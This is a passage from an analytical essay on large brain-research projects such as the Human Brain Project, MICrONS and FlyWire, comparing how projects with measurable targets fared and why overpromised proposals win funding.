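Marder also objected that Markram didn't plan to tune the model towards any particular result. He expected realistic biological data to make it work automatically. She called this "magical thinking" and said it depended on having no well-defined behaviour to compare the model with. An isolated column of cortex has no obvious output, since in a living brain it constantly exchanges signals with other areas. She asked how anyone could know whether such a model's output was sensible.

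Jirsa, who led part of the Human Brain Project, accepts that no single best set of parameters exists, but he doesn't think this defeats detailed modelling. He argues that different configurations can produce the same behaviour in real brains too, which helps them keep working after an injury, so a good model should have the same property. This is a fair reply, because a modeller can keep every combination of settings that fits the data and look for predictions they all share. But that changes the aim from building the one correct simulation to studying many possible ones.

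He is less optimistic about finding a test. He argues that neuroscientists can't yet define human behaviour well enough to test a simulation against it, and that they might not recognise a simulated brain that behaved correctly. He writes that validation "remains a big issue for the human brain", but he considers this a problem for neuroscience as a whole and doesn't hold it against Blue Brain. That seems right, but the problem should have made the project's leaders more cautious about promising a working brain by a fixed date.

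When the 2015 reconstruction appeared, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Michael Buice proposed an imitation game, modelled on Alan Turing's test for thinking machines. A trained observer would try to tell recordings of a brain from those of a computer simulation, and modellers would add a biological detail only if the observer could notice its effect. A simulation could have failed this test. Frégnac objects that a simulation might fool an observer who saw only the neurons' pulses, because neurons can produce identical pulses for different reasons. The observer would also need to see what was happening inside the cells.

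### The worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to simulate. Scientists have had a nearly complete map of its wiring since 1986, and its behaviour is simple enough to test a simulation against. Jirsa says that behaviour can't yet show whether a model is right, except possibly for simple invertebrates.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi and colleagues (2023) activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded. Even in this worm, signals often didn't spread as expected from the wiring map. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with, which the map doesn't show.

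In *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*, Zhao and colleagues (2024) connected 136 simulated neurons to a simulated body, which wriggled towards food much as a real worm does. This is a better test than the rat column faced, because anyone can see whether the worm reaches the food. But the team had adjusted the connection strengths to make the simulated neurons' activity resemble recordings, and other strengths might have worked as well. The model also covers fewer than half of the worm's neurons and a small part of its behaviour.

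### Build first, understand later

Markram had a serious argument for simulating the brain before scientists understood it. Experimenters will never measure every neuron and synapse, he reasoned, but the measurements they do have constrain one another. For example, the shapes of the cells and how densely they are packed rule out many possible wiring patterns. Combining the measurements in one model would fill some gaps and expose contradictions in the data. Scientists could then run experiments on the model that they could not run on an animal, and this would lead them to understand the brain.

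The corrected neuron count gives some support to the first half of this argument. The researchers noticed an inconsistency in the model, went back to the microscope, and found that the published counts were too low. A team that had waited for a complete theory of the brain might never have noticed the error.

The second half is much weaker. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested a version of it in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors that ran early video games. Enthusiasts had already reconstructed its wiring from microscope photographs and built a simulation that could run the games. So Jonas and Kording had the kind of working replica Blue Brain wanted, in which they could record or remove any part. Engineers also already knew how the real chip worked.

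"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor running video games. When transistors were removed one at a time, the loss of some stopped only *Donkey Kong* from starting. Those transistors carry out small, general operations that the game happens to need, but a neuroscientist might have concluded that they were responsible for *Donkey Kong*. Other methods found patterns in the chip's activity but didn't reveal how it processes information.

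Some of these methods may work better on evolved brains than on engineered chips. But the study shows that a perfect replica and complete data don't guarantee understanding, which is also a warning for interpretability researchers, who can inspect every number in an AI model. Unlike the Blue Brain team, Jonas and Kording knew that their replica worked, because it ran the games.

Without a check like that, a mismatch is easy to explain away. Markram said that if the whole effort fell short, one could at least conclude that "all you put into the model was not enough". That might be true, but if every failure means only that the model needs more detail, no result can count against the approach.

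The 2026 model raises a similar difficulty. When Isbister and colleagues simulated all eight areas together, activity stayed stable only when they set the target firing rates at a quarter or less of those recorded in live animals. At 30%, the network began firing in bursts. They argue that electrodes tend to miss quiet neurons, so the recorded averages are too high. This may well be correct, but one of the studies they cite for the size of the error used the same model, so an independent measurement would be more convincing.

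### A replica or a model with a purpose

The Human Brain Project's scientists eventually abandoned the idea of a complete copy of the brain, which they dismissed in their 2023 paper as unachievable and of doubtful use. Markram was not an author of that paper.

*The coming decade of digital brain research* (Amunts, Axer and colleagues, 2024), the final version of that paper, recommends building models for specific questions instead, keeping each model as simple as its question allows and adding data only if they make its testable predictions more accurate. Jirsa's epilepsy software, for example, leaves out individual neurons, but surgeons can check whether patients whose doctors used it have fewer seizures.

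Detailed models can have a purpose too. *Linking spatially distributed neuronal activation overlap to the limits of perceptual discrimination* used a model with only 6,410 neurons to study how well animals can tell apart different patterns of electrical stimulation. The model had already been extended to simulate patterns from real behavioural experiments, so its activity could be related to what the animals had distinguished. It covers a tiny piece of cortex, but it addresses a definite question, and its answer could be wrong.

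A brain replica isn't designed to answer a specific question, so its builders can always point to something it reproduces and its critics to something it lacks. Frégnac contrasts this with the race to the moon, which succeeded when the astronauts returned safely, and wonders what could objectively measure the success of Blue Brain or the Human Brain Project.

If a project's goal has no agreed test, nobody can show that it failed unless it misses a deadline. Blue Brain could have set itself a test even without a theory of the brain. For example, the team could have asked an independent laboratory to block one type of channel in real tissue and keep the results secret until the team had published its prediction, the largest error it would accept and the prediction of a much simpler model. If the simpler model had done just as well, the test would have given no evidence that the extra detail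 helped with that question. The confirmed calcium prediction shows that the project could do experiments of roughly this kind, but it never made its larger claim depend on one. Mapping projects are easier to judge because outsiders can at least count the neurons they have traced.

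## Did projects with measurable targets do better?

Campaigners for big brain projects often pointed to the Human Genome Project, which had a target that was easy to count, finished early, and produced roughly what its leaders had said it would. Several later projects also had countable targets, or at least a list of products to deliver. Most of them came closer to their goals than the Human Brain Project did, but they may have picked easier goals.

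### The Human Genome Project

The genome project, which formally began in 1990, aimed to read the order of the roughly 3 billion pairs of chemical letters, called bases, in human DNA. Laboratories broke the DNA into short pieces, read each piece, and used the overlaps to put them in order. Everyone knew roughly how many bases there were, so anyone could work out what share was finished. The laboratories also agreed to allow no more than one error in 10,000 bases, which a sceptic could check by sequencing the same stretch again.

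The organisers also tracked the cost of sequencing each base. Their 1990 plan set a target of 50 cents, and if the cost had stopped falling, they would have known years ahead that they were going to miss the deadline. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and around $1,000 by the mid-2010s. Most of that drop came after the project ended, thanks to machines that private companies developed.

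The Human Genome Project's leaders declared it complete in 2003, two years ahead of schedule. The clear target was one reason for the speed, and competition was another. Modic and Feldman note in *Mapping the human brain* that a company, Celera Genomics, launched a rival effort in 1998 and turned the work into a race. Calling the project complete was generous, since about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches, remained unread until 2022, but outsiders could say exactly which parts were missing.

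The medical promises fared worse. President Bill Clinton said in 2000 that the genome would transform the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most human diseases. It has helped with some cancers and many rare disorders. But common diseases usually involve many genes with small effects, and medicine has not changed as much as he predicted.

Advocates of brain mapping also cited the genome project's economic record. Alivisatos (2013) and ten colleagues, in their proposal for a "Brain Activity Map", expected economic benefits comparable to the genome project's, which they put at $800 billion from an investment of $3.8 billion. President Obama, quoted in *A Primal Analysis System of Brain Neurons Data*, claimed a return of $140 for every dollar invested in the genome project and went straight on to brain mapping and Alzheimer's disease. Both figures come from a 2011 study by the research organisation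 Battelle, which was funded by the foundation of a company that sold sequencing equipment. Battelle counted the activity of the whole genomics industry, much of which might have existed without the project. Even if the figures were right, they wouldn't be evidence that a brain project would bring similar returns.

### Why the brain is not the genome

Five directors of institutes at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) compared mapping the genome with mapping the brain in *Neuroscience Networks* (Insel, Volkow and colleagues, 2003). They wrote that the two kinds of mapping shared "some superficial similarities", such as large numbers of parts, with 3 billion bases in the genome and, by the estimate of the time, roughly 100 billion neurons in the brain.

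The main difference between the genome project and the brain projects is how much scientists knew when they started. Modic and Feldman cite the science writer John Horgan, who warned that the genome project rested on a basic understanding of genetics that was already decades old. Biologists knew how a sequence of bases determines which protein a cell makes, but neuroscientists have no equivalent rule for how the activity of neurons produces a thought or a movement.

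Tim Requarth's Nautilus article, *The Big Problem With “Big Science” Ventures*, takes this argument further. Requarth thinks the genome project, particle accelerators and the moon landing were engineering projects, extremely difficult but requiring no new biology or physics. He argues that a field is ready for "big engineering" only once it has a solid theory, partly because researchers can tell from the theory which details matter. Weather forecasters can ignore individual atoms because they know from physics that pressure and temperature are enough. Someone simulating a brain doesn't know whether to include every molecule, every cell or only the average activity of a region.

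Christof Koch, then chief scientist of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, told Requarth that the field's "dirty secret" was that nobody understood even the roundworm, whose wiring scientists had mapped almost thirty years earlier.

At a meeting in England in 2011, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste proposed developing tools to record "every spike from every neuron" in a neural circuit, a spike being the brief pulse a neuron sends out. Yuste (2017), in *The Origins of the BRAIN Initiative*, recalls that several participants called this impossible, too expensive or likely to produce more data than they could handle. George Church, a geneticist who helped start the genome project, stood up, visibly upset, and replied that critics had said exactly the same about that project.

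He was right about those three objections, which concern cost and technology, obstacles that engineers often overcome. But his reply doesn't address Horgan's point that neuroscientists might not know what to do with a complete recording of a brain, even if making one were possible and affordable.

### The BRAIN Initiative

On the evening of that meeting, Yuste, Church and three others drafted a proposal for a brain-recording project as large as the genome project. They sent it to the White House science office, where Tom Kalil was sympathetic to it, and spent the next year and a half answering the office's questions. Yuste recalls Kalil asking at one meeting whether they could be remembered as "the generation that solved the brain".

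The version of the Brain Activity Map proposal that Alivisatos and colleagues published in March 2013 was more specific than anything the Human Brain Project's organisers had promised about simulation. They thought it should be possible to monitor or control tens of thousands of neurons within five years and at least ten times as many within ten years. Within 15 years, they thought, scientists should be able to observe a million neurons, enough to cover a zebrafish's entire brain or several areas of a mouse's cortex.

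These targets have numbers and dates but don't specify a recording speed, even though the proposal's general aim was to follow neurons with millisecond precision. That same month, scientists at the Janelia research campus in Virginia published recordings from most of the roughly 100,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish, at a little under one picture per second. If slow recordings count, researchers had met the five-year target before the project began. In 2021, seven years ahead of the final date, a team at Rockefeller University recorded about a million neurons in mouse cortex, but at only about two pictures per second. A neuron can fire many times between two pictures. The method also detects calcium, which rises after a neuron fires, and can easily miss single spikes. Electrodes do catch single spikes, but only from thousands of neurons at once. Researchers have therefore passed the target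 number of neurons but are still a very long way from recording every spike.

Obama's BRAIN Initiative grew out of this proposal, but *BRAIN 2025*, a report by an NIH working group, replaced the recording targets with seven broader goals, from identifying the types of brain cell to finding the principles behind mental processes. Requarth approved of the initiative's design because it spread the money over many laboratories and didn't depend on one result. The drawback is that nobody can say when a goal such as finding the principles behind mental processes has been reached.

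The clearest exception was the BRAIN Initiative's list of brain cell types. *The NIH BRAIN Initiative*, an overview from 2018, describes a network launched in 2017 to build it, with a planned budget of $250 million over five years. Its scientists were to compile a comprehensive reference of the cell types in mouse, monkey and human brains, along with a three-dimensional atlas of the mouse brain. They largely succeeded, about a year late. They sorted the cells by measuring which genes were active in each one and grouping those with similar patterns. In late 2023 they published an atlas of the whole mouse brain based on several million cells, and a first draft for the human brain with more than 3,000 cell types.

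Even this target was harder to measure than it sounds, because the number of cell types depends on how finely one divides them. The mouse atlas has 34 classes at its coarsest level and about 5,300 clusters at its finest. The 2018 plan also included a "comprehensive neural circuit diagram", but no one has yet mapped every synapse in a mouse brain. NIH has since set up a separate programme, BRAIN CONNECTS, to work towards such a map.

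The initiative's funding has been much less steady than its goals. Congress funds it through both the regular budgets of ten NIH institutes and the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that set a different amount for each year up to 2026. The figures up to 2025 come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, and those for 2026 come from the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026).

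| Fiscal year | Regular budget | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $468 million | $152 million | $620 million |
| 2023 | $230 million | $450 million | $680 million |
| 2024 | $230 million | $172 million | $402 million |
| 2025 | $230 million | $91 million | $321 million |
| 2026 | $234 million | $195 million | $429 million |

Congress halved the BRAIN Initiative's regular budget in 2023, but a large Cures Act payment hid the cut that year. Congress has never restored the money, and the Cures Act payments have now ended. In spring 2026, 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million for 2027, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. In early December, Congress still hadn't settled the 2027 budget, and the stopgap law keeping agencies running was due to expire on the 11th, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's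 *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. If the regular budget stays where it is, the initiative will have about a third of what it had in 2023.

The BRAIN Initiative is still making grants, though on somewhat rushed deadlines. The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) reports a call for teams of three to six investigators, worth around $1 million a year, with 38 days to apply.

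This funding instability seems unrelated to the scientific results. The Cures Act set its payments years in advance, so they would have fallen whatever the laboratories found. Meeting a target evidently doesn't guarantee continued funding.

### MICrONS

MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) is the most useful case here because it promised both a measurable result and a broader advance. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, started the programme in 2016 and spent about $100 million on it. The measurable target was to map the wiring in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and record the activity of its neurons. The broader aim was to discover the algorithms the cortex uses and build better machine-learning systems from them.

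The mapping took three main steps. At Baylor College of Medicine in Texas, researchers showed a mouse videos and recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the parts of its brain that handle vision. The Allen Institute then cut the same piece of brain into more than 25,000 slices for electron microscopy. Finally, a team at Princeton used AI to trace the cells, and people corrected some of its mistakes.

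The MICrONS teams released their data in 2021 and published the main results in *Nature* in April 2025. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. Blue Brain's team had used rules to infer the connections in its block of rat cortex, but the MICrONS teams could observe connections directly. They found that neurons with similar responses to the videos connected to each other more often than their positions alone would predict. A modeller who estimated the wiring mainly from where the branches meet would miss this pattern.

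The map has known gaps. By the time of publication, people had thoroughly checked only a small share of the neurons, and the software often loses track of thin fibres. Many fibres also leave the cubic millimetre, so nobody can see where they go. Researchers can fill the gaps inside that volume by checking more neurons.

The machine-learning half of the project produced an interesting result, but nothing like the leap IARPA had hoped for. Some of the scientists trained an image-recognition program to imitate activity in a mouse's visual cortex, and it coped better with noisy pictures. AI improved enormously over the same years, mostly because companies trained larger networks on more data, and the mouse's wiring played no visible part. The influence has run mainly from AI to neuroscience, since the mapping would have been impossible without AI to trace the cells.

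IARPA never said what would count as finding a cortical algorithm, so even a sympathetic evaluator can't check whether the project has found one. Useful algorithms could still come out of the map, which appeared only recently.

### FlyWire

FlyWire is a project to map every neuron and synapse in the brain of one adult fruit fly. Janelia scientists had already sliced and photographed the brain, and a team led from Princeton traced the cells using software that drew heavily on work from MICrONS. Hundreds of scientists and volunteers then corrected the tracing online. The map, published in October 2024, contains 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The project was funded by a mix of grants, many of them from the BRAIN Initiative, so it has no single budget to compare with the result.

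Its leaders mostly promised a map that other scientists could use, and others very quickly did. Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned the map into a simulation of almost the whole fly brain, which they published alongside it. The simulation was extremely crude by Blue Brain's standards. All the neurons followed the same simple equation: each one added up its input, which decayed over time, and fired when the total passed a threshold. The strength of a connection depended on how many synapses the map showed, and a separate program predicted from the images whether each neuron excited or quietened others. The team could adjust only one number, the strength given to every synapse.

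The team then switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar and watched which others became active. The simulation identified neurons that help extend the fly's feeding tube. When the team used light to activate neurons in real flies, the results largely matched the predictions. The simulation also identified neurons involved in cleaning the antennae.

The model had so few adjustable settings that the team could hardly have forced it to produce the right answers. Its success is therefore good evidence that the wiring itself carries a lot of information about these behaviours. The behaviours are simple, though, with a short path from sensing to moving. The model also had no spontaneous activity, couldn't learn, and left out the chemicals that change how a whole circuit behaves.

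*In Silico*, a 2021 essay on brain simulation, warned that models built on wiring alone might be severely limited. The fly results show that a wiring map can be useful long before anyone has addressed that concern, though they don't refute it. FlyWire didn't explain the fly's brain, and its leaders hadn't made their funding depend on doing so.

### The Graphene Flagship

The Graphene Flagship studied graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick that is very strong and conducts electricity well. The European Commission chose it in the same contest as the Human Brain Project and gave both projects ten years and an announced budget of €1 billion each, so the two projects are the closest thing to a controlled comparison.

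The Graphene Flagship seems to have done much better. Frégnac says, apparently drawing on its final report, that the project delivered 60–70% of the specific applications it had promised. Its 17 spin-off companies raised more than €130 million from private investors. Relative to funding, it produced 13 times as many patent applications and seven times as many publications as other EU projects.

Frégnac also cites an economic study by WifOR, a research institute, which projected that the flagship would add €3.8 billion to the EU's economy and create 38,400 jobs between 2014 and 2030. The flagship commissioned that study, and part of the benefit had not yet occurred when WifOR calculated it. The investors' money is a much smaller sum, but it is more convincing because they had their own reasons to be careful.

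Graphene was probably also under less pressure to prove its case. Modic and Feldman observe that it never faced scrutiny as detailed as the Human Brain Project did. A determined critic might have found that some of the delivered applications were prototypes that nobody wanted to buy. The 60–70% figure is therefore best read as the project's own account, though it is at least a share of a countable total. Nobody could calculate such a percentage for the Human Brain Project's promise to emulate the brain's abilities.

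Frégnac thinks Graphene succeeded mainly because its leaders organised it from the start as an industrial project. They already had the material, which physicists had isolated in 2004, and needed to find ways to make and use it.

### Were the countable targets simply easier?

| Project | Main target | Money | Result | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | Read 3 billion base pairs | $3.8 billion | Declared complete two years early | 8% unread until 2022; medical benefits slower than promised |
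| BRAIN Initiative's cell census | List the brain's cell types | $250 million planned | Mouse atlas and draft human atlas | No complete circuit diagram |
| MICrONS | Map a cubic millimetre of cortex | About $100 million | 523 million synapses mapped | No major advance in machine learning |
| FlyWire | Map one fly's brain | Many separate grants | 139,255 neurons mapped | Simple behaviours predicted, brain not explained |
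| Graphene Flagship | Turn a new material into products | €1 billion announced | 60–70% of promised applications, by its own account | 30–40% of applications |

The projects usually met their countable targets and usually fell short when they promised understanding, cures or a new kind of AI. Part of this pattern arises because nobody can record a promise as met if it has no test, so vague promises will look worse than precise ones even if the scientists worked equally well. Five projects are also a small sample, and they are well known partly because they produced something.

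If Requarth is right, the targets were probably countable because the problems were already well understood. People can put a number on a goal only if they know what the finished product looks like, and by then they have often done the hardest thinking. On this view, the Human Brain Project's leaders could not have saved the simulation by writing a better target, because nobody knew how to solve the problem they had picked.

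This is largely true, but "easier" is not quite the right word, because the targets were beyond existing methods when the projects began. In 1979 Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, gave the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its neurons as an example of something it was no use asking for. *Input clustering and the microscale structure of local circuits*, a review from 2014, put the limit for mapping every cell and synapse at less than a cubic millimetre. IARPA launched MICrONS two years later, so its target was just beyond what anyone had managed. The genome project also began with methods that were far too slow and expensive to finish the job.

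These goals were difficult, but teams could measure their progress. A team that has traced a tenth of a cubic millimetre knows roughly how much work remains and can estimate whether its software is improving fast enough. After three years of looking for the cortex's algorithms, however, a team may be nearly there or looking in the wrong place, and its reports to the funder could read much the same either way.

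MICrONS gives the best evidence on this because both of its promises involved the same agency, budget and mouse, among other things. The mapping succeeded and the search for algorithms mostly didn't. Good management can't explain that difference. The two remaining explanations are that mapping was more tractable and that it had a clearer target. We can't tell from this programme which explanation is right, because the more tractable task was also the one with a numerical target.

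The projects also differed in ways other than their targets, which makes them hard to compare. Modic and Feldman stress that the European brain project was highly centralised and the American one highly decentralised, and they think such choices may matter more than the size of the budget. The genome project had a commercial rival, and the graphene project had companies that wanted to use its results. Any of these factors could have helped a project succeed, whatever its target.

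A measurable target certainly isn't enough to make a project succeed. Markram's promise of a simulated human brain had a date and, in effect, a number, 86 billion neurons, but the project still failed. A team with a big enough computer could simulate that many neurons without producing anything that works like a brain, much as researchers recorded a million neurons without catching every spike. The genome project's target worked because it directly measured what people wanted from the project. Although counting synapses is a fair test of a brain map, it is a poor test of whether anyone understands the brain.

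## Why do overpromised projects win funding, and what restrains the hype?

Goals that nobody can test often disappoint, but funders sometimes back them anyway. The Human Brain Project won its money in an open contest, after experts had assessed it twice. The reviewers weren't obviously careless, so the rules of the contest deserve as much attention as the winner.

### The Flagship contest

The European Commission invited ideas for Flagships in July 2010. According to the Commission's *Building FET Flagships* (2011), it received 23 proposals and gave the six best teams about €1.5 million each to spend a year working out a full plan. Science|Business' *Two biggest research projects in EU history get €2B go-ahead* (2013) reports that the six teams submitted their full proposals in October 2012 and that 25 experts evaluated them. The Commission announced the two winners three months after the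 teams submitted.

All the finalists made ambitious promises. The FuturICT team planned a "Living Earth Simulator" that would use data from a worldwide network of sensors to detect coming crises. The Robot Companions team wanted to build soft-bodied robots for lonely people, which its coordinator, Paolo Dario, said would be "more useful than going to the Moon" (*Europe to invest billions in multinational science initiatives*, Physics Today, 2011). Another team proposed tiny sensors that would warn people of danger, and a fourth proposed computer models for personalised medicine. The Graphene team promised to take its material from basic science to industry within ten years.

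The Commission had asked for ambitious proposals. A draft of the first call, *FET Flagship Initiative Preparatory Actions*, required goals to be "visionary and highly ambitious", and listed ambition first among the aspects to consider and plausibility last. Under the general scoring rules for such grants, impact and scientific quality each counted for 40% of the mark, and the work plan and the team together counted for 20%.

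Reviewers were still supposed to consider feasibility. The draft call specified a roadmap with "reasonable milestones", and Abbott (2013) reported in *Billion-euro brain simulation and graphene projects win European funds* that the two winners were judged the most likely of the six to achieve the advances they claimed. But it is hard to estimate a project's chance of success without first defining success. Prem, Lasser and Zergoi (2010) had recognised this problem in *FET Flagships*, a study for the Commission. They too put ambition first among their selection criteria, but advised that "it must be clear when it is fulfilled". Their report came out in the same month that the Human Brain Project's organisers submitted their first proposal, so it was probably too late for that round. The Commission had nearly two years to apply the advice to the final round, but still chose a project that aimed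 "ultimately" to emulate the brain's abilities.

Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who wasn't part of the Human Brain Project, doubts that it would have won funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal attached to it". He said this to *Nature*, in a report that Scientific American reprinted. His view can't be tested, but the graphene project won in the same contest without promising to solve a problem that nobody understood, though its leaders did make bold claims about the market for their material.

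Frégnac recalls that most participants doubted the ten-year simulation from the start, and he adds that delivering what they had promised was "probably, in most minds, not mandatory". He was describing other people's beliefs a decade later, so this isn't strong evidence about any individual. But if he is broadly right, the reviewers were scoring a claim that most of the people behind it didn't believe.

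### The winner's curse

A contest can produce disappointing winners even if every applicant is honest. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize.

Suppose a proposal has a true value V, but the funder sees only a claimed value C, which includes an honest error E:

C = V + E.

Let V and E be independent, each following a bell curve with an average of zero and a variance of 1. Zero then stands for the average proposal. Once the funder knows C, it has no reason to attribute more of it to V than to E, because the two have identical distributions. Their expected values must therefore be equal, and they must add up to C. So

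expected V, given C = C ÷ 2.

The variance of C is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of six independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. The best of six proposals will therefore claim about

1.27 × 1.41 ≈ 1.79

and be worth half of that on average, about 0.90. The winner is usually a good proposal, but it has usually also had a lucky error.

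Deliberate exaggeration does the most damage when some applicants exaggerate more than others, because the funder is then partly selecting for exaggeration. If all six applicants add 1 to their claims, the ranking stays the same and the winner is still worth 0.90. The funder is just more disappointed, unless it knows that applicants exaggerate and subtracts 1.

| Contest | Best claim, on average | What it is worth, on average |
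|---|---|---|
| Six honest proposals | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| Twenty-one honest proposals | 2.67 | 1.34 |
| Six honest proposals, error variance of 4 | 2.83 | 0.57 |
| Six proposals, all exaggerating by 1 | 2.79 | 0.90 |
| Six proposals, exaggerating by 1 on average, with a variance of 1 | 3.19 | 0.73 |

Applicants have a considerable incentive to overpromise. If five applicants are honest and the sixth exaggerates by 1 unit, the sixth's chance of winning rises from about 17% to about 35%.

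These variances are invented, and real reviewers don't take every claim at face value. But the comparison between the first and third rows probably applies to brain simulation. When a field has little theory, errors are larger, so the winning claim is more impressive but the winning project is worth less.

A contest still serves a funder better than picking one of the six honest proposals at random, which would give an average value of zero. A larger field tends to produce a better winner, but also one that falls further short of its claim. The mistake is to pick the proposal with the highest claim and then announce that claim as the expected result.

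### Promises that recruit and bind

The calculation leaves out what happens after somebody reads a promise, which sociologists of expectations study. Harro van Lente, a Dutch sociologist of technology, described the usual sequence in *Promising Technology* (1993). Researchers announce that something will be possible. Funders put it on their agendas, and other researchers join in because they don't want to miss out. By then people have spent money and changed their plans, so they treat the promise as a requirement the researchers must meet.

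The Human Brain Project followed much of this pattern. Frégnac observes that its grand metaphors were easy for the public to grasp, helped bring investors together, and were vague enough to support several interpretations. A theorist could join for the data, a computer scientist for the supercomputers and an official for the prestige, all without believing in the digital brain. This helps explain why so many sceptics worked on the project.

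The ten-year deadline was useful too. In his earlier essay, Frégnac points out that ten years is short enough to persuade funders they will live to see the result, and long enough for new technology to appear and give the project a reason to change its plans.

The promise later proved hard to withdraw. In 2011 Markram told *Science* that the end product would be "far more boring" than the public hoped, more like a hospital scanner that researchers book for half a day. In September 2014, the European Commission's *FET Flagships* (2014) still described the project as aiming for a "realistic computer model of the brain by 2023", although the contract the Commission had signed a year earlier set no such date.

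In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie similarly argued that the engineers who built nuclear missile guidance systems were more aware of the systems' uncertainties than the officials who relied on them. He called this the certainty trough. The officials were close enough to the technology to be committed to it, but not close enough to see its problems.

Funders also make promises. In January 2013, Science|Business reported that the two Flagship winners were guaranteed €1 billion each, whatever happened to the wider research budget. The following year, the European Commission acknowledged that it could not commit all of a Flagship's money at once. By then, either side would have been embarrassed to back out. Frégnac writes that a megaproject on this scale is "doomed to succeed" once it is funded, and that some of the officials overseeing the Flagships agreed.

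Most of this research consists of case studies, often of technologies already famous for hype. It explains well how a promise gathers support, but it can't show how often exaggerated proposals beat honest ones.

### Optimism or misrepresentation?

There are better data on construction projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002). Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast, the average overrun across all 258 was 28%, and forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Three years later, the same researchers found that new railways attracted only about half the predicted passengers.

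Flyvbjerg considers two main explanations. Planners may believe their own optimistic forecasts, or they may misrepresent the figures to get a project approved. In 2002, he and his colleagues favoured the second. They argued that if the errors were honest, forecasts would be too high about as often as too low, and planners would learn from experience. Interviews by Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, also supported this view. In them, forecasters described adjusting their figures until a project looked worthwhile.

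Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked this conclusion in 2018. They objected that Flyvbjerg measured overruns from early estimates, made before engineers had settled the design, and that an overrun doesn't prove anyone lied. Flyvbjerg replies to the first objection that politicians approved the projects on the basis of those early estimates. He seems right about that, for the same reason that it is fairest to judge a research programme by its original claim. But the critics are right that we can't infer anyone's motives from the numbers alone.

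Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau had already raised a more serious problem in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls: Deception or Selection?* (2013). They showed that the winner's curse can produce one-sided errors even when forecasts are unbiased, because governments tend to build the projects whose forecasts happen to look best. One-sided errors alone therefore don't show that planners were dishonest. Wachs's interviews are better evidence of misrepresentation, though they don't show how common it is.

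Brain projects differ from railways in an important way, since engineers know how to build a railway. The Human Brain Project also spent less than planned and fell short on results, so it resembles railways that attracted fewer passengers than forecast more than railways that went over budget. The motives behind it don't fit neatly into either of Flyvbjerg's categories. Markram gave every sign of believing in the simulation. Many of his colleagues apparently didn't, but they had little reason to say so during the funding contest.

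### The case for bold goals

The Commission argued that even before either project began, the size of the prize and the ten-year term had raised the scientific level of the proposals. The Commission was hardly a neutral judge, but the general idea is plausible, because ordinary grant review does seem to penalize originality. In an experiment published in 2016, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues asked 142 researchers to score 15 medical research proposals, and the most novel ones got lower scores. A contest that asks for ambitious proposals might correct this bias.

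Bold goals may also attract people. O'Leary, despite his remark about the ridiculous goal, credits the Human Brain Project with building lasting communities of scientists. But the goal and the plan built around it also drove some people away. According to Frégnac, Germany's network of Bernstein centres for computational neuroscience withdrew just before the grant started, after theorists had clashed with Markram over the roadmap. They were among the people best qualified to work on a brain simulation.

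The economist Albert Hirschman made a subtler defence in 1967, arguing that planners underestimate both a project's difficulties and their own ability to overcome them, so a little ignorance gets worthwhile projects started. Flyvbjerg tested this on 2,062 projects and found that only about a fifth fitted the description. In the rest, unexpected benefits did not match unexpected problems. Lavagnon Ika, who studies development projects, fairly objected that Flyvbjerg had reduced Hirschman's idea to a comparison of costs and benefits. Still, anyone relying on Hirschman's argument needs evidence that unexpected benefits commonly make up for unexpected problems, and Flyvbjerg's figures suggest that they don't.

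The claim that scientists need permission to take risks has better support. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two groups of similarly accomplished American biologists. One group had ordinary NIH grants. The other had support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people for longer, tolerates early failure and doesn't require them to promise a breakthrough. The Hughes group produced many more highly cited papers, and also more flops. The comparison isn't a randomised experiment, but it suggests that scientists will take risks if failure doesn't end their funding.

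So the defence justifies bold goals but not confident claims about achieving them. The Human Brain Project's leaders could have proposed the same simulation and put its chances at one in twenty. But a rival might then have claimed near-certainty and won the funding. Individual applicants can't easily solve this problem, so it is mostly up to funders to change which proposals win.

### What might restrain the hype

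Releasing money in stages limits the loss once a project has started. The five remedies below are meant to work earlier, when the funder is choosing which projects to fund.

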